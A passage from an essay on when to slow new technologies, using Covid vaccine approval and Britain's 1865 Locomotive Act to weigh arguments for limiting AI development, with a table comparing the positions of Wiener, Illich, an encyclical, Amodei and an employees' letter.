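People can also close a gap by speeding up the slower side, as regulators did with Covid-19 vaccines. Normally a company finishes its trials and submits all the results together. In 2020, British and European regulators saved time by reviewing results as they arrived, but they still required a large trial. Britain authorised the first vaccine in December, less than a year after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence.

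That success took a lot of money and attention, which regulators concentrated on a few products. They would have needed many more staff to treat every new drug the same way.

Some work is also hard to speed up. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill, and a citizen needs time to hear an objection and think about it. Leicht gives a newer example, the oversight of AI companies. Several American bills would rely on regular reports, but a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports if AI were rapidly building its successors. Monthly reports would be better, but someone would have to read three times as many.

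Governments should therefore try to remove idle waiting before they slow a technology down, because this is cheaper and doesn't delay any benefits. Slowing the technology becomes easier to justify once people can't do the remaining work faster without doing it worse.

### Held to walking pace

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 held steam-powered road vehicles to walking pace. It limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, down from ten and five under an 1861 law. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

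The law was more reasonable at the time than jokes about it suggest. Petrol cars did not yet exist, and the law applied to heavy traction engines. These damaged roads and frightened horses, and a bolting horse could kill its rider.

Parliament dropped the national requirement for a red flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk in front of the vehicle, and the speed limits remained. These rules also applied to the light cars that arrived in the 1890s. In January 1896 a policeman on a bicycle chased Walter Arnold through a village in Kent and caught him driving at eight miles an hour, four times the limit. He is often described as the first person in Britain convicted of speeding. Later that year Parliament exempted light vehicles from these rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

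The Act is evidence that a limit can outlast the reason for it. Legislators wrote it for one kind of machine and took about a decade after the first petrol cars to change it. It is much weaker evidence that cautious laws destroy industries, although people often cite it as proof. French and German companies did lead the early car industry, and British drivers could hardly make good use of a car limited to walking pace. But Britain also had an excellent railway network, which reduced the demand for road vehicles, and nobody can observe how its car makers would have done without the Act.

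The Act also restricted only how vehicles were operated, and only in Britain. Engineers elsewhere continued to develop cars, which Britons later bought. A national limit on AI development might fail in the same way, although the Act did protect British horses regardless of what happened in Germany.

The story also doesn't show that roads are better without limits. Parliament abolished the speed limit for cars in 1930. More than 7,000 people died on British roads in 1934, and the next year a limit of 30 miles an hour took effect in towns. That limit has lasted through enormous changes in cars because it is based on how dangerous a fast car is to a pedestrian.

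Palmer compares human review of every AI decision to the man with the flag. The comparison is fair for routine decisions that people can easily reverse, but less fair to Amodei's proposal. The flag slowed every journey, whereas the waiting period would apply to only one use of a new model and would end after a few months.

### Limits that end and limits that don't

Amodei's main argument for slowing development depends on risk, so it would no longer apply if researchers proved that advanced AI was safe. The letter's argument would also no longer apply, except for its concern that society needs time to strengthen oversight. Illich's argument would still apply, because his driver loses time even in a car that never crashes. The encyclical's concern would also remain, because people can want a say in a decision that wouldn't injure them.

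Wiener's argument assumes both that people can't always understand a machine quickly enough to correct it in time and that its mistakes can do harm.

These differences affect what each argument would allow:

| Argument | What it would slow | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Machines that people can't predict or stop | Fast machines with well-tested behaviour and a carefully chosen purpose |
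| Illich | Operation above the community's chosen limit | Any technology below it |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Changes that would leave people no chance to object | Changes that people have discussed and can still reverse |
| Amodei | Development of the most capable AI | Faster development once safety work has caught up |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Any pace until governments decide to use the brake |

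A limit justified by risk should come with a test for ending it. If Amodei's waiting period became law, the agency would need to state what evidence would persuade it to shorten the wait, or the rule could outlast its purpose as the Locomotive Act did. Safety evidence can't end a limit based on participation or equality in the same way, so the people who live under that kind of limit have to decide from time to time whether they still want it.

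The case for limiting the pace of development is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, researchers have a specific use for the extra time, and competitors will accept the same limit. AI research seems to meet the first two conditions, but competitors have not yet agreed on a limit. Limiting how fast systems operate requires much less, because an agency that lacks the staff to review its cases can process fewer of them immediately, without a treaty or a theory of how fast society should change.
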